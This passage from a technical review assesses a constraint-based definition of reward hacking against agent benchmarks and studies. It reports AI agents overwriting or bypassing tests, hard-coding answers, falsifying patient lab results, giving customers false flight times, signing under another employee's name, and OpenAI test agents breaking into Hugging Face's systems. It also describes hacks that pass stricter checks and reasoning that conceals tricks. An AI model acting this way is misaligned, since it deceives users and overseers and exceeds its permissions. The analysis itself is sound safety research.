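Recording attempts and successes separately also causes problems, because "attempt" is less precise than "success". *Incident-Arena* includes probing for solution files in its attempt category, and reports that the category consists mostly of actions that did not affect the outcome. An agent may look through a folder to find the answers or just to see what the folder contains. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of cheating in agent evaluations, found that ordinary logs establish a link to the reward for almost no attempts.

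A failed attempt can also lead directly to a successful one. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed a missing sign-off for 14 orders. It first tried to sign under another employee's name, but the software rejected the command. The agent then released the orders through an emergency option.

A violation can still do harm when the reward is low. Suppose an agent frees storage for a job by deleting mailboxes that a court has ordered a company to keep, and the job then crashes. The agent earns no reward, but the mailboxes are gone. *MC-CPO* rates policies with a severity score, the relative return multiplied by the size of the violation. The score would be low for a policy that did this regularly, because a low return reduces it "regardless of violations". A low score therefore means only that the policy does not combine high reward with violations.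 Designers need a separate count of violations to know whether the policy is safe.

### Benchmarks that score success and compliance separately

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tests agents that operate websites and reports "completion under policy", the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task without violating any policy. Subtracting this from the ordinary completion rate gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but violated at least one policy.

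Those two rates do not divide the failures into clean ones and violating ones. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a system for making web agents safer, also reports the share of runs that comply with policy, whether or not they succeed. With all three rates, anyone can work out the remaining combination:

$$\text{violated and failed} = 1 - \text{completion} - \text{compliance} + \text{completion under policy}$$

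For example, if an agent completes the task in 60 percent of its runs, complies with the constraint in 70 percent, and does both in 45 percent, then 15 percent of its runs succeed with a violation, 25 percent fail without one, and 15 percent fail with one.

Cao and colleagues give enough figures to separate clean successes from corrupt ones in their customer-service tests, though not to divide up the failures.

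| Model and task | Succeeded cleanly | Succeeded with a violation | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-5, airline | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 9% | 31% | 60% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68 percent against 61), but Kimi-K2-Thinking had more successes without a violation. The published figures don't include how often runs both violated policy and failed, but a minimum can be calculated for Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks. It took an action against policy in 64 percent of those runs, and at most 31 percent can have been successes with a violation, so at least 33 percent must have violated policy and failed. This fits the robot tests by Lyu and colleagues,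 in which most runs with a violation were also failures.

Lee and colleagues designed *Unfinished-Bench* so that an agent can fully meet its goal only by breaking a rule. The agent works in a simulated organisation, where it might be asked to pay a research grant when the payment needs two signatures and has only one. If it keeps the rule, the best it can do is finish part of the work and report back. Program code checks the goal and the violation separately, and the violation counts whether or not the agent meets the goal.

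Twelve openly available models broke the rule in 32.2 percent of runs when it was written in an internal document, and in 4.7 percent when the user stated it. Lee and colleagues repeated the runs with instructions to keep going until the task was done and automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. The rates rose to 43.6 percent for the document rule and 8.5 percent for the user's rule. Few of the violations came from missing the rule. In 98.3 percent of the document violations in these repeated runs, the agent had displayed the rule before it first used a work tool.

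Since the tasks were otherwise the same, the 11.4-point rise is good evidence that the models committed some of the violations in order to finish. Low violation rates are harder to interpret. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tool at all, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the job.

### Violations that did not earn the reward

Definition 3.3 requires a high return and broken constraints from the same policy, but does not require any connection between them. For example, the two-action tutor might always choose "progress" and earn 0.6, but also write each student's name to a public file, which a privacy constraint forbids. The file has no effect on the reward. At $\rho = 0.6$, the tutor has a high return and a broken constraint, so it counts as reward hacking, although it earned every point by teaching. Designers who relied on this label would look for a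 flaw in the reward, when they should be stopping the tutor from publishing names.

Olukola and Rahimi's constraints for their tutors make this less likely, because a tutor usually earns reward by breaking the ones on cognitive demand and engagement. The definition does not require other designers to choose such constraints.

Cao and colleagues report real cases of the same kind. A customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to move a booking to the next day on the cheapest economy flights. The agent told the customer that one flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m., but it entered the right flights in the database and received full reward. The reward depended on the database, so the wrong time did not affect it. In another case, GPT-5 told a human colleague that a customer was a Gold member after looking up a record that showed otherwise. The grader checked only that the agent had looked up the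 record and left the database unchanged.

Many corrupt successes may be like this. False statements about policy made up 47.8 percent of the violations in Kimi-K2-Thinking's corrupt airline successes and 29.7 percent in GPT-5's. A false statement can affect the result by changing what the customer asks for, so the share that made no difference is uncertain. These violations still matter, because a real customer would have gone to the airport six hours early, but "corrupt success" is a better name for them than "reward hacking".

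A program that overwrites its tests but would have passed them is harder to classify. Wong and colleagues, whose model could replace its tests, do not count such an answer as a hack. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies the same loophole and counts every answer that defines its own tests as an attempted hack. It divides these attempts into strict hacks, attempts accompanied by a correct solution, and failed attempts. If a constraint forbids replacing the tests, an attempt accompanied by a correct solution meets both conditions of the two-part definition, even though the replacement was unnecessary.

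One model in that study made an attempt in 90 to 99 percent of its answers at every level of difficulty. But its rate of strict hacks was about 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third of the problems than on the easiest third, because it had a correct solution more often on easy problems and so fewer of its attempts there counted as strict hacks.

The unnecessary attempts also seem to be part of the same strategy as the ones that earned reward. In one training setup, a stronger check audited every answer that passed the weak tests. Across three training runs, about 20 percent of answers late in training still attempted to overwrite the tests, and about 10 percent were strict hacks. When hacks caught by the audit received a lower reward, strict hacks disappeared and attempts fell to at most 0.12 percent. If overwriting the tests had been a habit unrelated to the reward, many of the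 unnecessary attempts should have remained after this change.

### Removing the violation

The obvious repair is a counterfactual test. Remove the violation, hold everything else fixed and measure how much return is lost. If $\pi^{-}$ is the policy $\pi$ without its violations, the lost return is

$$\Delta = J(\pi) - J(\pi^{-})$$

A third condition could then require $\Delta$ to be greater than zero. The tutor with the public file has $\Delta = 0$, so it would no longer count as reward hacking.

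A case from Li and colleagues passes the test easily. An agent recruiting for a clinical trial has a target of at least 50 invitations a day. The database holds 55 patients, of whom 30 have a lab result low enough to qualify. The other 25 have a result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model, Minimax-M2.7, called these 25 results data entry errors and replaced them with lower ones, which made all 55 patients eligible. Without the false results, it could have invited only 30 patients and would have missed the target.

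The test is less clear when a violation can be removed in several ways. In the two-action task, Olukola and Rahimi trained a tutor without constraints, and its return was 0.999. When they blocked "hack", the return fell to 0.0005, because the tutor had hardly learned to do anything else. A tutor trained to keep the constraint had a return of 0.600. The lost return is therefore about 1.0 compared with the same tutor with "hack" blocked, and about 0.4 (the constraint's multiplier) compared with a tutor that learned an honest alternative.

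Comparing with an honest alternative is usually better, because it shows how much cheating adds to the reward an agent could have got anyway. Blocking an action instead measures how dependent this particular agent has become on cheating. But the best honest return is the constrained optimum, which researchers rarely know. It is also hard to hold the rest of a long run fixed. If an agent reads a forbidden file early on and uses the contents an hour later, the researcher can't remove the reading and leave the later steps unchanged. The agent has to run again from that point, many times if its behaviour is random.

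Removing a violation to see whether the reward changes is also unreliable when the reward had two sufficient causes. For example, a program might replace its tests and also contain a correct solution. It would pass the real tests without the replacement, and it would pass the fake tests even if its solution were wrong, so this method implies that neither produced the reward. The same problem occurs with two violations. An agent that edits the tests and also hard-codes the expected answers will keep its reward if a researcher removes only one of these. Removing all violations together solves the problem for multiple violations, but not for the first program, whose correct solution would still earn the reward.

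Applying the test to a policy instead of a single run largely solves this problem. Suppose a policy solves 60 percent of its tasks but always replaces the tests, so it always passes. Without the replacement it would pass only 60 percent, so its return would fall by 40 points, even though the replacement made no difference in most runs. Definition 3.3 is about policies, so this is the natural level for the test. The exception is a policy that solves every task and still replaces the tests. Breaking the rule doesn't increase its return now, but may do so when the tasks get harder.

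Researchers can often approximate the test without running it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put agents in a programming environment where they could easily edit the test files or hard-code answers. They checked for edits, asked a language model to judge, and ran each program on tests the agent had never seen. If an agent edits the visible tests but its program passes the hidden ones, the edit probably wasn't necessary. The hidden tests added little to a good judge for detecting hacks, but detecting an edit doesn't establish that it was necessary.

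Task design can also establish in advance whether full reward requires a violation. In *ImpossibleBench* and *Unfinished-Bench* it does, because no honest solution earns full reward. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) instead tests whether models take shortcuts when honest solutions are available. A model that used an exploit there might have found an honest solution and earned the same reward without it.

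Even a positive $\Delta$ does not prove that a policy is reward hacking. In one of the airline cases from Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered a new booking. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The judge recorded a violation because the agent had not done what the customer had agreed to. The grader gave full reward because the database was unchanged. It would have given none if the booking had gone through, so the reward depended on a violation that the agent had no chance to avoid. The counterfactual test should count only violations that the policy itself committed.

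### Correct answers without a recorded gain

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi looked for reward hacking in the records of two real mathematics platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and the Chinese platform behind the XES3G5M dataset. They count an event whenever a student answers correctly but the data show no gain in mastery. They found 90,485 events in 340,988 interactions on Junyi Academy (26.5 percent) and 6,269 in 199,605 in XES3G5M (3.1 percent). They say both rates confirm that the reward hacking pattern exists in deployed systems.

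However, a correct answer without a gain can be innocent, because the student may already have learned the material. In Junyi Academy's records, upgrades mark mastery. If a student needed five correct answers in a row for an upgrade, four of the five would count as events even with perfect teaching. A student at the highest level would produce an event with every correct answer, and review exercises, which help people remember what they have learned, would produce many.

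The gap between the platforms probably reflects how Olukola and Rahimi measured mastery. XES3G5M has no upgrade signal, so they estimated mastery there with a moving average of correct answers. That average rises after almost any correct answer, so few correct answers could occur without a gain and count as events. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the gap to the students, who answered 65 percent of questions correctly on Junyi Academy and 83 percent on XES3G5M. But an event requires a correct answer, so the XES3G5M students had more chances to produce one, and they produced far fewer. If those averages hold for the interactions counted, about 41 percent of correct answers on Junyi Academy were events, compared with 4 percent on XES3G5M.

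The samples are also smaller than the headline figures. The paper's abstract gives the Junyi Academy rate next to a total of 16.2 million interactions, but the rate is based on about 2 percent of them.

More importantly, the counts don't test either condition of Definition 3.3. They come from student records, which include neither a policy whose return we could compare with the best return nor a limit on how many events are acceptable. The counts also don't show that the platforms gained any engagement by withholding learning. The 26.5 percent is mainly a reason to run a better test, which would give similar students either familiar exercises or new ones at the right level. If the familiar exercises kept students on the platform longer and taught them less, that would be evidence that engagement and learning can diverge.

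### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and judged in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Lee and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report, write that the agents had been trained to be persistent, rarely gave up, and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve, some of which were impossible.

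If anyone had written down a constraint against attacking other companies, the agents clearly broke it. METR's judgment about their motive does not establish whether they gained any reward, because an agent can study a scorer in order to score higher and still score nothing. On an impossible task, any reward would have had to come from a violation, so the counterfactual test would be easy to apply. On the other tasks, a researcher would have to compare the agents' scores with what they would have earned without the break-in. Comparing them with agents that did not take part could mislead, because the agents that joined may have been the ones that were stuck.

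Whether a violation produces reward also depends on the period over which rewards are compared. An agent that learns about a scorer may gain no reward from this in that run, but the knowledge could raise scores in later runs if the agent can store it or pass it on.

If no score rose, the incident was an unsafe failure and not reward hacking under Definition 3.3. It was still far more serious than a program overwriting its own tests and getting a full score.

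## What the list of constraints must cover

Under Definition 3.3, a policy with a high return that satisfies all its constraints is "effective, not hacking". This label is only as reliable as the list of constraints. Designers may leave out a constraint, write one that forbids good work, or measure one badly. They can also remove a constraint by permitting what it forbids.

### The boat that broke no rule

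The racing boat that circled a lagoon for points is a standard example of reward hacking, and the two-part definition misses it. The agent outscored human players, so its return was high, but nobody had given it a constraint. When the list of constraints is empty, the violation norm is zero for every policy, so the boat counts as effective.

After watching the boat, designers could add a constraint, such as a limit of one hit per target per lap. The boat's behavior would then count as reward hacking, but the designers would have recognized the hack before they had a constraint against it. A list that grows this way records tricks people have already seen, and the next agent may find a new one, such as crossing the finish line back and forth to reset the limit.

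Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes this objection to constrained reinforcement learning in general. If the reward doesn't capture the true objective, an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward. Singha defines reward hacking as a proxy reward far above the true reward for some action in some state. This definition doesn't mention constraints, so the objection follows almost directly from it. Olukola and Rahimi use the term differently, so the objection doesn't prove them wrong. The boat example is a stronger reason for concern, because most people would call the boat's behavior reward hacking under any definition.

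Singha's own remedy has the agent keep several separately trained estimates of each action's value and collect ratings from several simulated annotators. The reward gets less weight where the estimates or the ratings disagree, because it looks unreliable there. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents with this remedy. The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with disagreement. The boat would be a hard case because hitting its targets reliably earned points, so the value estimates would probably agree after thousands of circuits. The annotators would not disagree either if they all thought that hitting a target deserves points.

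Making the list longer can also weaken the test. The norm in Definition 3.3 gives the constraints equal weights that add up to 1, so a policy that always breaks one of $k$ constraints and no others has a norm of $1/\sqrt{k}$. With three constraints this is 0.58, but with 16 it is 0.25, so the policy could still count as effective at $v = 0.25$. Designers can avoid this by giving important constraints more weight, which Olukola and Rahimi allow, or by giving each constraint its own budget.

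### A constraint inferred from an expert

Designers can try to infer a missing constraint from an expert's behavior instead of writing it down. Anwar and colleagues tested this in LapGridWorld, a simplified version of the boat race. An agent moves around a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid, one step clockwise or anticlockwise at a time. The designers want it to go clockwise, and it earns 3 points each time it steps onto a square marked with a dollar. An agent trained only on the reward steps back and forth onto the same dollar square and earns more than an expert who goes around the track.

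Stepping back and forth earns 3 points every two steps, or 1.5 per step. Going around the track earns, per step, 3 points multiplied by the fraction of squares that have dollars. Cheating therefore earns more unless at least half of the squares have dollars.

The method starts with the reward, a simulator and recordings of an expert (a single run was enough in LapGridWorld). A small neural network gives each move a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means that the move is forbidden. Training then repeats two steps:

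1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding the moves that the network currently forbids.
2. Compare the agent's moves with the expert's, and adjust the network to raise the scores of the expert's moves and lower the scores of moves that only the agent makes.

An extra term in the second step pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids only what is needed to explain the expert's behaviour. In LapGridWorld, banning anticlockwise steps would be enough, because an agent can't step back and forth without them.

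The trained agents reached the expert's level of reward in a version of the track that ends the run at the first violation. A variant of an existing imitation method did equally well, so this result doesn't establish that the network had found the right constraint. Anwar and colleagues ran a harder test, inferring constraints from one simulated robot and applying them to two others. The new robots matched an expert only with constraints from the team's own method. Constraints from two other methods apparently forbade too much, since the robots using them committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints altogether.

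The inferred constraint can depend only on the current state and action. This is enough in LapGridWorld, where a single step in the wrong direction reveals the cheating. A limit of one hit per target per lap depends on earlier hits, so the network could not learn it unless the state recorded them.

The method also needs a demonstration from an expert who knows what the designers want, and the network learns that expert's habits as rules. If the expert takes a detour for no good reason, the network may classify the shorter route as a violation.

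### A tutor that explains too much

The mastery-only tutor earns reward only when its simulated students learn, which is what its designers want. It still counts as reward hacking at $\rho = 0.3$ and $v = 0.25$, mainly because it explains too much. In Olukola and Rahimi's results, 40.2 percent of its actions are detailed explanations, which have a cognitive demand of 0.4, and 27.3 percent are simple explanations, which have a demand of 0.2. These pull the tutor's average demand down to 0.393, just below the required 0.4. If the tutor had never broken the demand constraint, its norm would have been 0.24 instead of 0.33, and it would have counted as effective.

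Students learned about as much from this tutor as from the constrained one. The table gives the average gain in mastery per concept over a session.

| Tutor | Struggling students | Average students | Advanced students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery-only | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Constrained | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Multi-objective | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Engagement-only | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

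The mastery-only and constrained tutors never differ by more than 0.001. With either tutor, advanced students mastered one concept per session and the others mastered none.

Olukola and Rahimi justify the demand constraint by citing educational research in which students learn more deeply by doing something than by listening, and they warn that undemanding lessons may do harm over a longer period. The simulation cannot test this because its sessions are short and each kind of action adds a set amount to mastery, scaled to the student. The constraint could still be right about real students. If it is, simulated mastery leaves out part of what the designers want, and the mastery-only tutor is also training on a proxy.

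Even if demanding lessons are better, an average is a crude way to require them. A tutor that encourages the student six times and challenges them four times in every ten interactions has an average demand of 0.4, which just passes the demand constraint. A tutor that alternates detailed and simple explanations averages 0.3 and fails, although in the simulation students learn from explanations but not from encouragement. The first tutor might still violate the progress or engagement constraint.

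The choice of minimum also affects which tutor looks safer. Olukola and Rahimi rescored the recorded sessions with minimums from 0.30 to 0.50 and windows of four lengths. With a minimum of 0.40 or less, the constrained tutor had the lower severity score in 11 of 12 combinations. They write that it did in all 12, but their table shows one exception. With a minimum of 0.45 or 0.50, the mastery-only tutor had the lower score in all eight combinations. The constrained tutor might have done better if they had retrained it under the higher minimums.

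### Unsafe answers that pass the safety check

Designers often cannot measure a violation directly, so they train a model to recognize one. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when such a model makes mistakes. In the procedure they analyse, a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, a safety model rejects those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. They define safety hacking as selecting an answer that passes the learned safety check but violates the true safety criterion.

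A researcher who applied the two-part definition to the procedure's own records would find high reward and no violations, and would call the procedure effective.

The failure happens in two stages, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination and amplification. First, the safety model wrongly accepts some unsafe answers. The reward model may then score those answers above the safe ones, and this happens more often when there are more candidate answers.

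In their simplest example, the language model has only two possible answers. It writes the unsafe one with probability $\varepsilon$, the safety model wrongly accepts it, and the reward model scores it above the safe one. The procedure therefore returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears at least once among the $N$ samples, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N$$

If the language model writes the unsafe answer once in a thousand times, the probabilities are as follows.

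| Answers sampled | Chance of returning the unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

In this example, the safety model and the reward model are both correct on 99.9 percent of the answers. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller reduces their average errors but doesn't remove the problem, because someone who samples enough answers will still almost certainly get the unsafe one.

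Wachi and colleagues prove a general result about the highest scores. Suppose that above some score, which may rise with $N$, the expected number of safe answers shrinks to zero while the expected number of wrongly accepted unsafe answers grows without limit. The chance of returning an unsafe answer then approaches 1. Their upper bound implies that if safe answers dominate the highest scores in the same way, that chance approaches zero, and sampling more answers makes the procedure safer. The safety model's average accuracy doesn't determine which of these happens.

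Designers can limit the amplification by choosing less aggressively. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the accepted answers, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the final choice departs from a random pick among them. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{\chi^2 \, \kappa (1 - \kappa)}$$

With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, this is about 11 percent, however many answers the model writes. With $\chi^2 = 0$, the choice is random and the chance is exactly $\kappa$, so this approach limits the effect of the safety model's mistakes but does not correct them.

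A small amount of cheating in the training data can also grow as training continues. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle as two files, one for the solution and one for the test, and let them change both. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2 percent of these, o4-mini had cheated, for example by making the test always return true. They trained smaller models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating in more than 96 percent of cases, although neither had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after the same training.

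### Acts that somebody permitted

Replacing a test file is a violation if the instructions forbid it and obedience if they ask for it, although the program doesn't solve the problem in either case.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, varied the permission and kept the task the same. Their main subject is how cheating spreads from one AI agent to another, but they began by training four openly available models separately on hard programming problems. The instructions described three tricks for passing the tests, such as ending the test program with a success code before it checks anything. Hu and colleagues then added one of five endings:

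- a request to use the tricks, to help find weaknesses in the training environment;
- a statement that passing the tests is the only goal;
- no further guidance;
- a prohibition;
- a prohibition with the warning that "only dangerously misaligned AIs" would do such things.

A program counted as a confirmed hack if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter evaluation that blocked all of them. Every model learned to hack, whichever ending was used. The prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it modestly, but nearly all the programs that passed the ordinary tests were still hacks.

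Under the two-part definition, these very similar policies fall into different classes. Those trained under a prohibition count as reward hacking. Those trained to use the tricks on request count as effective because they earn high reward and break no rule. Those trained without guidance also count as effective, since nobody stated a constraint for them to break.

Permission had a larger effect on the reasoning the models wrote before the program. The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks in which that reasoning openly described the trick, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8.

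| Model | Requested | Passing is the only goal | No guidance | Prohibited | Prohibited with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

With three of the four models, a researcher who read the reasoning to find violations would miss many more hacks under a plain prohibition than under a request. After training with the warning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify the tricks as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, so forgetting what they do doesn't explain the difference. But when asked about using them in its own program, it often described them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

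It makes sense for permission to affect whether cheating counts as reward hacking. A model that cheats because its designers asked it to help find weaknesses in their tests isn't disobeying them. But a laboratory could then cut its reported rate of reward hacking to zero by permitting everything, even if the programs still solved none of the problems and the reward was still flawed.

A better reason to permit hacking during training is that it can make a model less likely to hack afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) show this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions that hard-code the answer to a visible test. In the inoculated version, each training prompt also asked for code that works only on that test. They then removed the request and gave the model new problems. It wrote more correct solutions and hacked less often than a model trained on the same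 solutions without the request. They hypothesize that the request prevents the model from learning to cheat when nobody has asked it to.

With two of the four requests tested, the inoculated model did better than before training, although every solution it trained on was a hack. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing is not enough by itself. The wording can matter a lot. In a separate experiment on flattery, changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" in the request made it much less effective.

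These experiments used supervised learning, in which the model copies given solutions. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model finds the hacks itself and earns reward for them. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, from which Hu and colleagues took their three tricks and five endings. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), that study applied inoculation prompting to the training, and Anthropic's risk reports describe the method's later use on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as only partial.

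A researcher who applied the two-part definition during inoculated training could find frequent cheating but no violations, because the prompts include requests to cheat. The useful measurement is how often the policy cheats under deployment prompts, which don't permit cheating.

### Adding the intended outcome to the list

Designers could try to close all these gaps by adding one more constraint, that the policy must do what they intended. To check it, they need a number for the intended outcome, which is the true reward. Suppose the policy's true return must be at least $\tau$. A policy is then reward hacking if its proxy return is high and

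$$\lVert \mathbf{v}(\pi) \rVert_w > v \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < \tau$$

This condition catches the boat, but it requires knowing the true return, which the two-part definition was meant to avoid. If $\tau$ is the true return of a reference policy, the condition is the same as one of the two in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Without this condition, we can check whether a policy satisfies the listed constraints, but we can't be sure that the list is complete.

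The tutoring definition already contains part of the intended outcome, because the progress constraint requires mastery to rise and the engagement constraint limits engagement reward relative to mastery reward. Of the norm's three constraints, only the demand constraint is about what the tutor does rather than what its students learn. The next table separates the two kinds of constraint. The norm in the third column uses only the progress and engagement constraints, weighted equally.

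| Tutor | Average gain in mastery | Norm from the two mastery constraints | Demand constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-only | 0.012 | 0.611 | 70.8% |
| Multi-objective | 0.013 | 0.618 | 58.0% |
| Mastery-only | 0.018 | 0.292 | 39.1% |
| Constrained | 0.017 | 0.287 | 5.8% |

With $v = 0.3$, the mastery constraints alone would pass the two tutors whose students learned most and fail the other two. The demand constraint alone would also fail the mastery-only tutor. In this simulation, then, the constraints that measure the intended outcome do most of the useful work, and the doubtful verdict on the mastery-only tutor comes from the one that doesn't. (The agreement is partly built in, because Olukola and Rahimi set the progress threshold so that the mastery-only tutor would usually pass.)

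Mastery is easy to measure here because the software that simulates the students also sets their mastery. A real tutor can only estimate mastery from students' answers. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that their guarantees apply to estimated mastery, which may differ from true mastery. If lucky guesses raise the estimate, a tutor could satisfy both mastery constraints by asking questions that are easy to guess.

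Designers who can measure the intended outcome may still need a proxy for training, because the measurement may be too slow or expensive to use at every step. They could use the measurement to check a sample of runs afterwards. If a policy cheats in 1 percent of its runs, for example, an accurate check of 300 random runs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. The designers would have to keep this check out of training, because a policy trained on it could learn to exploit its mistakes too.

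Hu and colleagues trained the models on the ordinary tests and kept the strict ones for auditing. They inspected 400 of the programs they had labelled as hacks and confirmed that all of them were hacks. But the strict tests used the same inputs as the ordinary ones, so a program with hard-coded answers could pass both. In a second set of training runs, where the models had learned about the test software from documents instead of the prompt, such programs made up most of the Qwen models' passes on the strict tests. They did not count as hacks because they contained none of the three listed tricks.
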